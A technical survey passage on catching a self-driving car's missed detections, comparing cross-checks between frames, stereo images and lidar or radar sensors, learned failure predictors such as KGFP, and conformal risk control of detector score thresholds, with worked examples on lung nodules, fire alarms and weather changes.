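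## Checking the detector against a second source

A monitor that reads the detector's own activations gets little information about a missed person who barely changed them. Another source may provide more. A pedestrian hidden in shadow in one frame may have been clearly visible half a second earlier, and lidar can detect the pedestrian however dark the street is. Engineers therefore compare the detector's output with a second source and treat any object that only the second source reports as a possible miss. The second source can be another image from the same camera, a second camera, a different network or another kind of sensor.

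Comparing a detector with a second source catches a miss only if the second source detects the object. If a camera detector misses 100 pedestrians and the lidar also misses 20 of them, the comparison can reveal at most 80. A lidar that detects 95% of all pedestrians might still detect only half of those the camera detector missed if both tend to miss distant pedestrians.

### Neighbouring frames and stereo pairs

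*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that looks for missed cars by comparing a detector's output on pairs of similar images. One version uses successive frames and a tracker, a program that follows each detected car from frame to frame. Suppose the detector finds a van in frames 1 to 5 but not in frame 6. The tracker still estimates where the van should be in frame 6, and if no detection overlaps that position with an IoU of at least 0.5, the system records a suspected miss.

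The other version uses a stereo pair, two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears further to the left in the right-hand image, and this shift, called disparity, is larger for closer objects. If the detector finds a car at pixel column 600 in the right image and the disparity there is 30 pixels, the car should be near column 630 in the left image. If the detector finds nothing there, that is a suspected miss.

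Many of these suspected misses are not real. A tracker can drift off a car, disparity is unreliable for small objects, and a false detection in one image looks like a miss in the other. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the real misses using features such as the position and size of the suspected box and its overlap with other boxes. They trained the detectors, tracker and classifier only on images from a video game, then tested them on KITTI. The table gives the average precision for identifying real misses among the suspected ones.

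| Detector | Frames, no classifier | Frames, classifier | Stereo, no classifier | Stereo, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors, and its inconsistencies were the most reliable sign of a miss even without the classifier. The frame and stereo comparisons found mostly different misses. With RRC on KITTI, they predicted 1,335 and 1,509 misses respectively, but only 493 were the same.

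The scores in the table cover only suspected misses. A car that the detector missed in every frame and in both cameras is never suspected, so it can't lower the scores. Adding the predicted misses to the detections had a smaller effect, raising the detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.9 to 4.2 percentage points.

Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the detector first finds the car ten frames later, the collision may already have happened. They mainly wanted to find misses in recorded drives without hand-made labels. In recordings from Oxford, they found that some intersections had about twice as many predicted errors per frame as similar-looking ones.

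A tracker can also lose an object that the detector found earlier. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. During the first nine frames, the tracker still has the vehicle and the detector doesn't, so comparing the two can raise an alarm. After that, neither has it, so the comparison raises no alarm in the last frames before the crash.

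These methods run the same detector on nearly identical images, so many of its mistakes recur. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can also repeat their mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) repeatedly prompted such models to list the objects in an image. On its object-detection data, 76% to 99% of the misses recurred in every repeated call.

A different model was a better check than a second call to the same model. In a related task, where models zoomed in on the relevant area and then clicked on a target, a second call to the same model caught 40% to 50% of the remaining errors, while a different model caught 68% to 78%. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) reports a smaller difference for boxes drawn around the wrong object. Another pass of the same model changed the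 AUROC for recognising wrong boxes by 0.012 or −0.014, depending on the method, while consulting a model from another family raised it by 0.018 to 0.030. Wrong boxes are not misses, but this result also suggests that repeating the same computation adds little.

### Scoring the raw image with a separate network

A separate network can also estimate from the camera image alone whether a vision system will fail. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues built such a monitor for a small drone flying through a forest. The drone's vision system estimated depth from a single camera and used the estimates to choose among 78 short flight paths.

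The monitor was trained on flights recorded with an additional stereo camera, whose depth measurements served as ground truth. Each image's label was the share of flight paths that the vision system had correctly marked as safe or as leading to a collision. A network processed both the image and the motion between successive frames, and a simpler model turned the network's features into a failure score between 0 and 1. The stereo camera was a second source during development, but the drone did not need it once the monitor was trained.

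Daftry and colleagues then tested how much the depth error fell when they discarded the images with the worst scores. Their monitor reduced the error more than the vision system's own uncertainty estimate did, and the same was true with two other ways of estimating depth. For the least reliable of these, the system's own uncertainty was only slightly better than chance.

In flight, a score above 0.5 made the drone move sideways, up or down for three seconds, without turning, to get better images. With the monitor, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene, much further than without it. The monitor raised alarms for overexposed images, fast rotation and open ground, which it had not been trained on. Nobody had ground truth during these flights, so individual alarms could not be checked.

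This method works with any vision system whose errors developers can measure, and it can reject an image before the system processes it. But it has no information about how the system handles the current image. It learns which kinds of image tend to cause failures, much like the monitors in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues that used features unrelated to the detector. It also cannot reveal a person the camera did not capture.

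### Finding the objects that a detector missed

A planner cannot locate a missed object from a score for the whole image. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to draw boxes around the cars that a detector had missed. The method treats the detector as a black box, using only its output and not its internal values.

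Yang and colleagues ran the detector on labelled KITTI images and kept the 5,184 images in which it had missed at least one car. They then trained a second network to find only the 13,265 missed cars in these images from the camera image. They let the network learn its own features because the usual explanations for misses were incomplete. These explanations are that a car is heavily hidden, cut off by the image edge, more than 50 metres away or under 25 pixels tall, but for two detectors, more than 28% of the missed cars met none of these conditions.

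On the test images, the second network found 1,703 of 1,933 missed cars, a recall of 88.1%. It also drew 375 wrong boxes, so its precision was 82.0%. Much of its task was simply to find cars, because the detector, an SSD model trained on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC, found only 35% of the cars in the KITTI test images. A perfect car detector that marked every car as missed would have had a precision of about 65%. The second network's higher precision suggests that it also learned something about which cars SSD misses.

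Every test image also contained a miss, so the results do not show how often the network raises false alarms when the detector has found everything. This matters more for a good detector, because it misses nothing in most frames. Yang and colleagues found that adding the predicted boxes to SSD's output raised its F1 score by 40 percentage points on the KITTI test images, but by only 8 on nuScenes and 5 on images from a video game, both of which are less similar to KITTI.

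If the second network is good at finding cars that the first one misses, a vehicle can use the boxes from both. It would still miss the cars that neither network found, and comparing the two networks would give no warning of those.

### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

In Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), Zimmermann and colleagues also train a monitor on a detector's labelled misses, but their monitor combines the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without human labels. They reason that DINO may supply information about a scene, such as signs that one person is partly hidden behind another, that is hard to extract from the detector's own features.

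The detector is a large version of YOLOv8, and the failure label covers only people:

z(x) = 1 if the detector missed at least one labelled person in image x, and 0 otherwise

A person counts as found if a detection scoring at least 0.5 overlaps the labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

For each image, KGFP takes YOLOv8's feature maps at three resolutions, with grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and combines them. DINO processes the same image separately and summarises it in 768 numbers. In a step called cross-attention, the YOLOv8 features then take in information from the DINO summary. Finally, one small network, or encoder, turns the resulting features into a vector of 64 numbers, e_pr, and another encoder does the same for the DINO summary, giving e_wk. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors:

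s(x) = (e_pr · e_wk) / (‖e_pr‖ ‖e_wk‖)

The score s is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score means that the detector has probably found everyone. During training, (1 − s)/2 is the estimated probability of a miss, and the encoders learn to make it match the failure labels. YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the 64,115 COCO training photographs that contain people, 90% of them to train the monitor and 10% to set its threshold. They chose the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of the images in which the detector missed nothing. This gave a minimum score of 0.843, an angle of about 32 degrees. At that score, the estimated probability of a miss is about 8%, so the monitor flags an image with a 10% estimate.

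The detector found 64.3% of the people in the 2,693 COCO test images, but 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted. The table below gives the share of people found, and each monitor's figures count only the images it accepts. The last column is the average over the six unfamiliar sets, which include cartoons, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Features | Trained on labelled misses | COCO | Unfamiliar sets |
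|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | YOLOv8 | No | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | YOLOv8 | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | YOLOv8 | No | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Classifier | DINO | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP with an ordinary classifier instead of the angle | YOLOv8 and DINO | Yes | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| KGFP | YOLOv8 and DINO | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

Nearest neighbour and ViM are the OOD scores described earlier. GRAM, a third OOD method, compares an image's correlations between feature-map channels with those of familiar images. The table is consistent with the earlier AUROCs on the COCO test images, where KGFP reached 92.9% and the three OOD methods were close to chance.

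#### What explains the improvement

The angle between the two vectors accounts for little of the large difference between KGFP and the OOD methods. The OOD methods were fitted only to images in which the detector had found everyone, so their training included no misses. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the monitors trained on labelled misses a fairer comparison. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier lowered the result by only 0.8 points on COCO and did not change it on the unfamiliar sets. Even the 0.8 points may be little more than variation between training runs, since what appears to be the same KGFP model scores 85.1% instead of 84.5% in another of their comparisons.

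It is also unclear how much the second network contributes. DINO's features alone raised the share of people found only to 69.1%, so the detector's features matter. But the published comparisons do not include a monitor trained on the same labels with only YOLOv8's features, and such a monitor might come close to 84.5%. Replacing DINO with one of three other general-purpose networks made little difference, giving results between 84.4% and 84.8%.

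The COCO test images contain four people on average, so some of the improvement could come from rejecting the most crowded ones. As with *LFA* and *TRIM*, a baseline based on the number of detected people would show how much the monitor adds.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP and set its threshold on COCO photographs that YOLOv8 had also trained on. KGFP still worked well on the test images, but its false-alarm rate on them may not be 5%.

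According to the paper's conclusion, the detector finds 85% of people at a 5% false-alarm rate on both familiar data and novel visual domains, but the average in the paper's own results for the novel domains was 34.2%. The best result was 71.4%, for images with rain, snow or fog, compared with 66.1% without a monitor. In the tattoo images that the monitor accepted, the detector found only 11.9% of the people, so the monitor's acceptance of an image does not guarantee that the detector works on it.

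#### Whether unfamiliar images must separate the two vectors

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that using the angle makes KGFP safer on unfamiliar input. If an input is unfamiliar to either the detector or DINO, they expect the two vectors to point in different directions, which triggers an alarm. They base this on the fact that two random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For random directions in 64 dimensions, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so a score of 0.843 would be nearly seven standard deviations above the mean.

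The calculation is correct, but an unfamiliar image does not produce random vectors. The encoders apply the same learned functions to every image, so an unfamiliar image with features similar to those of safe training images gets a similar score. Such overlaps occur, as with the dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. KGFP trains the encoders to separate the two vectors only for COCO images with a missed person, and its training includes no unfamiliar images.

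The two vectors are also not independent. The detector's vector takes in information from DINO through cross-attention, so an error in DINO's summary affects both. The training also doesn't require the two vectors to describe the scene in comparable ways. In the extreme case, the DINO encoder could produce nearly the same vector for every image, and the angle would then work like an ordinary classifier on the detector's vector. Zimmermann and colleagues checked that the average cosine stayed below 0.9 during training, which rules out both encoders producing the same vector for every image, but not the DINO encoder alone doing so.

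The experiments also provide no evidence that the angle gives special protection. On the unfamiliar sets, an ordinary classifier did as well as the angle at choosing which images to accept. The nearest-neighbour method, which used no labelled misses, came within 1.4 points of both.

KGFP has to run DINO in addition to YOLOv8, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not measured the delay this adds. They suggest checking only every few frames of a video, but a miss between checks would go unnoticed until the next check. KGFP also does not indicate where in the image the missed person is.

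### Comparing cameras, lidar and radar

All the networks described so far process camera images. Lidar and radar can find objects that the camera did not capture at all, because they emit their own signals and do not depend on daylight. Engineers can compare the lists of objects from each sensor.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, did this for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, a lidar and a radar, then combines the results. The monitor compares pairs of these four outputs, and each comparison covers only the area near the road that both sensors can observe. If A and B are the lists of obstacles in that area, the test for a missed object is

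FAIL if |A| ≠ |B|, otherwise PASS

where |A| is the number of obstacles in A. Two further tests match the obstacles in the two lists and fail if a pair is more than 2.5 metres apart or has different classes.

The counting test is simple, but errors can cancel out. If the camera misses a pedestrian and also reports a nonexistent obstacle, both lists may have the same length. The position test may still catch the error if the false obstacle is far enough from the pedestrian. If both sensors miss the pedestrian, all the tests can pass.

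Antonante and colleagues calculated how such shared errors limit what the monitor can diagnose. If every test reliably failed whenever one of the outputs it compares had an error, the monitor could correctly identify any combination of up to five errors. If a test can pass when all the errors it checks for occur together, the limit falls to three. If a test can pass whenever there is any error, the guarantee disappears.

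They tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with scenes such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed correctly indicated whether there was an error in 89% of the test samples. Identifying which sensor was wrong was harder. Their best overall method, which combines the test results with the probability of each error, had 85% precision and 67% recall.

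Another scene shows both the benefit and the limit of comparing sensors. A deer crosses the road in front of the car. At first no test fails, and comparing the sensors cannot reveal the danger because the radar has not yet detected the deer. As the car gets closer, the radar detects the deer but the camera does not, so the comparison test fails and the monitor raises an alarm.

Engineers can also use different algorithms on the same sensor. *Perception Simplex* (2022) notes that running identical copies of a program does not protect against an error in the algorithm, because every copy has the same error. It therefore adds a simple geometric method that detects obstacles in the lidar data and that engineers can verify. *HALO* (2025), a safety system for a self-driving racing car, runs a geometric method and a neural network on the lidar data and adds a separate radar detector. The radar can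 detect obstacles too far away to appear in the lidar data, but each of the three methods can still miss objects.

### When one cause affects both sources

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event makes several components fail at once. Fog can cause one, because it scatters the light that both cameras and lidar rely on. A stereo pair of cameras does not protect against fog, and neither does a second network that processes the same image.

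The effect can be large even if the sensors otherwise fail independently. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them in fog. In clear weather, the camera and lidar detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. In fog, the camera detector misses 40% and the lidar detector 30%. In either weather, a miss by one detector does not make a miss by the other more likely.

| | Pedestrians | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
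|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 490 | 390 | 121 |

Overall, the camera misses 4.9% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 3.9%. If these misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian about 19 times, but this actually happens 121 times. Comparing the sensors would therefore reveal 369 of the camera's 490 misses, or 75%, instead of the 96% expected under independence. The correlation between the two sensors' misses is only about 0.24, which might look harmless in a test report.

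The result could be worse if fog density also varies or if both sensors have trouble with the same distant people. If the camera missed all 300 pedestrians that the lidar missed in fog, the comparison would reveal only 100 of the camera's 400 misses.

Some researchers have been more optimistic that errors will be independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes combining three subsystems that use different technologies and treating a situation as safe if at least two of them do. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two sensors make different errors. A camera may miss an object, while a lidar may report a false one because particles in the air reflect its light.

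Lidar detectors can also miss objects in bad weather, however, as Yatbaz and colleagues note. If the camera and lidar in the example both missed a pedestrian in fog and the radar found her, majority voting would let the two wrong sensors outvote the radar. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would catch this case, but it would also go off for every false radar detection.

Errors can also be correlated in good weather. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) studied several neural networks and concluded that engineers can't assume their errors are independent, even if the networks use different data sources. Its experiments did not cover sensors as different from each other as cameras, lidar and radar.

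*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other shared causes, such as software that delays or freezes the data before the system combines it. A calibration fault, in which the system has the wrong position or angle for a sensor, can shift every object while each sensor still appears to work normally. A comparison could then show misses that never happened, or hide real ones by matching the wrong objects.

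Engineers can find such problems by counting joint misses separately for each condition. This takes a lot of data, because the two sensors in the example jointly miss only about one in 10,000 pedestrians in clear weather. A test with 9,000 pedestrians might contain no joint misses.

A monitor for unfamiliar or degraded conditions can help here because it does not need either sensor to find the pedestrian. In the example, a monitor that recognised fog perfectly would flag all 1,000 pedestrians in fog, including the 120 that both sensors miss. Comparing the two sensors' detections would reveal 89 of the camera's 90 misses in clear weather. Together, the two checks would leave about one silent miss among 10,000 pedestrians, but the fog alarm would also go off for the 600 pedestrians in fog that the camera detector had found.

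## Limiting the miss rate by calibrating the threshold

The monitors described so far try to catch individual misses, and all of them let some through. Another approach, conformal risk control, limits how many objects the detector misses. Engineers lower the detector's score threshold until it misses few enough objects on labelled images, with a small correction so that the limit also holds on average for new images. The method needs no second network or sensor and works with any detector that scores its boxes. It limits only the average miss rate and raises no alarms, so the detector can still miss a pedestrian without warning.

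### The selection rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control*. To apply it to an object detector, engineers collect n labelled images that the detector has not trained on and that represent the conditions of use. These are the calibration images. For each image i and each possible threshold t, the engineers compute a loss, here the share of the image's objects that the detector misses:

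L_i(t) = objects missed at threshold t / labelled objects in image i

The loss for an image is the share of its objects that the detector misses, or 0 if the image has no objects. The method requires a loss that never rises when the threshold falls. This loss qualifies because lowering the threshold only adds boxes, so an object that already had a matching box keeps it. Duplicate removal doesn't change this, since a box never deletes one with a higher score.

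Let R̂(t) be the average loss over the calibration images. The engineers choose the highest threshold t for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target miss rate. With 999 calibration images and a target of 10%, this becomes 0.999 · R̂(t) + 0.001 ≤ 0.1, so the measured miss rate must be at most 0.099/0.999, or 9.91%. Suppose the detector misses 10.3% at a threshold of 0.30, 9.95% at 0.25 and 9.8% at 0.24, with no other thresholds available. The engineers have to choose 0.24, because 9.95% is below 10% but not below 9.91%.

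The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible next image, where the detector misses everything. A miss rate of 9.91% on 999 images gives a total loss of 99. If the next image adds a loss of 1, the total is 100 over 1,000 images, or 10%. The correction is larger for small calibration sets, and with too few images no threshold can satisfy the rule.

| Calibration images | Highest measured miss rate allowed, 10% target | Highest measured miss rate allowed, 1% target |
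|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | None |
| 49 | 8.16% | None |
| 99 | 9.09% | 0% |
| 999 | 9.91% | 0.90% |

The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new image is at most α. The proof assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to be the new one. If the engineers could include the new image, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 is at most 10%. That threshold would not depend on which image was new, so the expected loss on the new image would equal the average, at most 10%. The threshold they actually use cannot be higher, because they assumed the worst possible loss on the new image. Lowering the threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 10%.

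The method is only slightly stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, under some extra conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which is 9.8% in the example. They also tested the method on finding polyps in images of the gut, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the network missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the loss on the other 781 images averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

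### Lung nodules in CT scans

Radiologists look for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer, in CT scans of the lungs. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to an existing nodule detector. They calibrated only its score threshold, aiming to find 90% of the nodules in a scan on average.

Averaging by scan can give a different detection rate from pooling all the nodules. Suppose the detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. It has found 83% of all the nodules, but the average over the two scans is 70%. The usual way of evaluating nodule detectors pools all the nodules, so a detector can do badly on a few patients without much effect on its score.

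The scans came from a public collection in which four radiologists had marked nodules independently and then reviewed one another's marks. All four marked only 928 of the 2,669 nodules of 3 mm or more that at least one of them had marked. Because of this disagreement, Hulsman and colleagues made four test collections, which differ in how many radiologists had to mark a nodule for it to count. They split each collection into calibration and test halves 10,000 times and compared the calibrated threshold with a fixed one of 0.5.

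| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Threshold 0.5: nodules found | Threshold 0.5: false detections per scan | Calibrated: nodules found | Calibrated: false detections per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 71.3% | 1.7 | 90.7% | 118.4 |
| At least two | 83.4% | 2.1 | 90.7% | 14.2 |
| At least three | 90.3% | 1.7 | 91.4% | 2.3 |
| All four | 90.6% | 2.0 | 91.4% | 2.8 |

The calibrated threshold reached the target in every collection, but the number of false detections ranged from about two per scan to more than a hundred. Systems in clinical use typically produce between one and four. The detector had trained on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, so it gave many of the more doubtful nodules very low scores. To find 90% of those, the threshold had to be so low that the output was useless to a radiologist.

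The small collections also show the effect of the correction. The one that required three radiologists had 98 scans, so each calibration half had 49. With that many scans, the rule allowed a measured miss rate of only 8.2%. Every scan in the four collections contained at least one nodule. In a screening programme, where many scans contain none, the number of false detections could differ.

Hulsman and colleagues found that choosing the threshold that finds 90% of the calibration nodules gives almost the same result. However, conformal risk control comes with a proof, and the size of its correction shows when there are too few scans. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduces false detections by including the calibration step in the network's training. On polyp images, this lowered the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target, with the same guarantee on misses.

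### Sequential risk control

A driving system also needs to know where each object is and what it is, and *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to both. Its method, SeqCRC, calibrates the score threshold, a margin that enlarges every box, and a cut-off for which classes are listed with each box. For example, a box might be somewhat larger than the detector drew it and have the label "pedestrian or cyclist".

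SeqCRC sets the score threshold first, then the margin and the class cut-off, all with the same calibration images. Ordinary conformal risk control does not cover this, because the second step depends on a threshold that was itself chosen using those images. Andéol and colleagues therefore compute the threshold twice. The detector runs with a threshold that includes the worst-case correction, while the margin and class cut-off are calibrated with one that leaves it out. The uncorrected threshold is the same or slightly higher, so the second step sees the same boxes or fewer and produces margins that are large enough for the boxes the system will use.

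They tested SeqCRC on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With the DETR detector and a total target of 10% for errors in position and class, the setting with the best compromise between box size and number of classes kept 26.4 boxes per image, made their sides about 1.4 times as long, and listed 8.7 classes per box. With a target of 20%, it kept 24.0 boxes, enlarged them by only 4%, and listed 0.9 classes per box, since some boxes got none. Other settings were much worse, and one way of pairing boxes with objects gave more than 40 possible classes per box.

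The guarantee on misses is weaker than it sounds. The losses that Andéol and colleagues used for the score threshold only check whether there are as many boxes as labelled objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian and reports a shadow instead, the count is right and the loss is 0. The later steps take positions into account, but they may pair two objects with the same box, so a pedestrian without her own box can count as found if the enlarged box of a nearby car covers her.

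Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) repeated part of the experiment for *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. With YOLOv8, the score threshold kept 11.5 boxes per image, compared with 11.7 in the original, and the loss was on target at 2%. The boxes needed much less enlargement than Andéol and colleagues had reported, 1.3 times instead of 3.9 in one setting. Taylor and colleagues think the original code misplaced YOLOv8's boxes when it processed several images at once.

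### Alarm thresholds for fire and smoke

A fire alarm only needs to detect whether an image contains fire or smoke, so its loss is 1 if it misses such an image and 0 if it doesn't. With this loss, conformal risk control reduces to an older method, split conformal prediction. Each calibration image with fire or smoke gets a score, such as the highest confidence of any box. With 999 such images and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score, which leaves 49 images, or 4.9%, below it.

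*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested this on two small public detectors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then split the D-Fire dataset's 4,306 test images into calibration and test halves 200 times. For a target miss rate of 5%, the typical calibrated threshold was 0.28 for YOLOv8n and 0.42 for YOLOv5s. In the table, false alarms are the share of images without fire or smoke that set off the alarm.

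| Target | YOLOv8n: missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

Both detectors met all three targets, but lowering the target from 5% to 1% multiplied the false alarm rate by four or five. Combining the three most confident boxes into one score reduced false alarms slightly. Ignoring very small boxes greatly increased them, to 19.1% and 21.9% at the 1% target, because some of the hardest images show only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke.

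### What the average leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over images, not to each image. If a detector finds everyone in nine images and no one in the tenth, its average loss is 10%, and it meets a 10% target. Andéol and colleagues note that without further assumptions no method can guarantee a miss rate for each image. A failure predictor is still needed to decide whether to trust the detector on the current frame.

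An average can also hide poor performance in one category. With the 5% target, Sandireddy's alarms detected more than 99% of the images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so these images may matter most. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each category, but each category then needs enough calibration images of its own.

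The average is also taken over many possible calibration sets, but the engineers have only one. In the polyp experiment, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so some sets gave a miss rate above 11%. Other methods, such as Learn then Test, need more data but keep the miss rate below a chosen limit with a stated probability, for example 95%, over the choice of calibration images.

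### Missing boxes and extra boxes

Lowering the threshold can recover only objects that have a low-scoring box. The breakdown by Miller and colleagues showed that some missed objects never got a usable box. Sandireddy's worst misses had a score of 0, meaning that the detector drew no box in the image even at a minimum confidence of 0.001. In the road images that Taylor and colleagues used, 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box at the same minimum, so no threshold could reduce the miss rate to 10%.

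The theorem excludes this case by assuming that, at the lowest threshold, the loss on every image is no higher than the target. Real detectors violate this assumption whenever an image's only object gets no box. The violation hardly matters if the average loss at the lowest threshold is well below the target and there are many calibration images. If the average is above the target, the guarantee fails, so engineers should measure the miss rate at the lowest threshold before promising a limit.

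This calibration doesn't limit false detections either, and the nodule study had 118 per scan. Controlling the share of detections that are false in the same way is harder, because that share can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. A lower threshold might add a shadow, which raises the share, and then a real pedestrian, which lowers it again. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their rule can fail by an arbitrary amount when the loss can both rise and fall. Andéol and colleagues tried replacing it with the closest loss that only falls as the threshold is lowered, but the replacement was generally too high to meet any useful target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still work if there are enough calibration images for the number of thresholds considered.

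Successfully limiting false detections can cause more misses. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used Learn then Test to limit the share of wrong car detections from a lidar detector to 1%. To meet this limit, the system had to reject most of the correct detections too, typically keeping no more than a third even when Patel and Jung chose and used the threshold under the same conditions.

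### When the conditions change

All these guarantees require the calibration images and the new ones to be exchangeable. For a car, this means the calibration images must have the same mix of weather, light and places as the roads it will drive on. Suppose 5% of the calibration images show fog, and the detector misses 8% of objects in clear weather and 40% in fog. Its average miss rate is 9.6%, within a 10% target. In a week when half of the frames are foggy, it misses 24% of objects at the same threshold.

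Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a limit on the miss rate that holds under any change of conditions. The limit rises by the sum of the distances between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's, with each distance on a scale from 0 to 1. With 999 calibration images, a distance of 0.0001 each raises the limit from 10% to about 20%. The real miss rate may be much lower, but the proof no longer guarantees that.

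If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions. In the extreme case, only the foggy images count. If 49 of the 999 images are foggy, the correction is as large as it would be with 49 images in total. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this idea to data that drift over time. Taylor and colleagues point out that the distance between the old and new conditions is unknown in practice, so engineers have to guess the weights.

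A related problem is that frames from the same drive are not independent evidence, as in the TRIM tests. Engineers can treat each drive as one unit and use its average loss, but then a 1% target requires at least 99 drives. Patel and Jung compared counting frames with counting whole drives when they moved thresholds to a new condition, such as from clear weather to rain. When they counted frames, 168 of 240 tests showed whether the threshold still met its limit, but only 5 did when they counted drives.

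### A clear job for OOD detection

In the invented example earlier, a perfect OOD detector caught only 17% of the errors because most errors occurred in familiar frames. A calibrated threshold limits the miss rate in familiar frames. An OOD alarm means that this limit may no longer hold, whether or not the object detector has missed anything in the current frame.

The OOD detector should therefore compare new frames with the calibration images rather than the training images. It also has to track the mix of frames over time. If 5% of the calibration images show fog, a single foggy frame is not unusual, but a long run of them is.

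*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such changes. It ranks each new input's score among the scores of the calibration data. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test works like a gambler who bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, and it raises an alarm if the gambler's money ever grows to 100 times the starting amount. As long as the data are exchangeable, the game is fair, and the chance of this happening is at most 1%.

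WATCH also tries to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, and the system already predicts well for them, WATCH adjusts its weights instead of raising an alarm. If the patients are much older than any in the calibration data, it should raise an alarm. Recognising a harmful change requires the true outcomes, which a hospital learns later but a moving car does not. The part of the test that uses only the inputs would work in a car, but the frames would need to be spaced far apart, because consecutive frames are not exchangeable even in steady weather.

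### Driving in changing weather

Taylor and colleagues studied what a car should do once it detects that conditions have changed. They kept YOLOv8 unchanged and calibrated its threshold separately for each type of weather in DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather types, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits. With separate thresholds, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% in every type of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

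Darkness was a bigger problem. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days gave a miss rate of 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating on night images brought the rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a planner to use.

The method also requires the car to monitor conditions so that it can select the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not reliably separate fog from other weather. A clock or a light sensor could at least distinguish day from night.

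Their proposed alternative lets the engineers set the exchange rate between the two kinds of error. A setting λ states how many false detections they would accept to avoid one miss. A separate model estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object, using the detector's own values for that box, and the system keeps the box if

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

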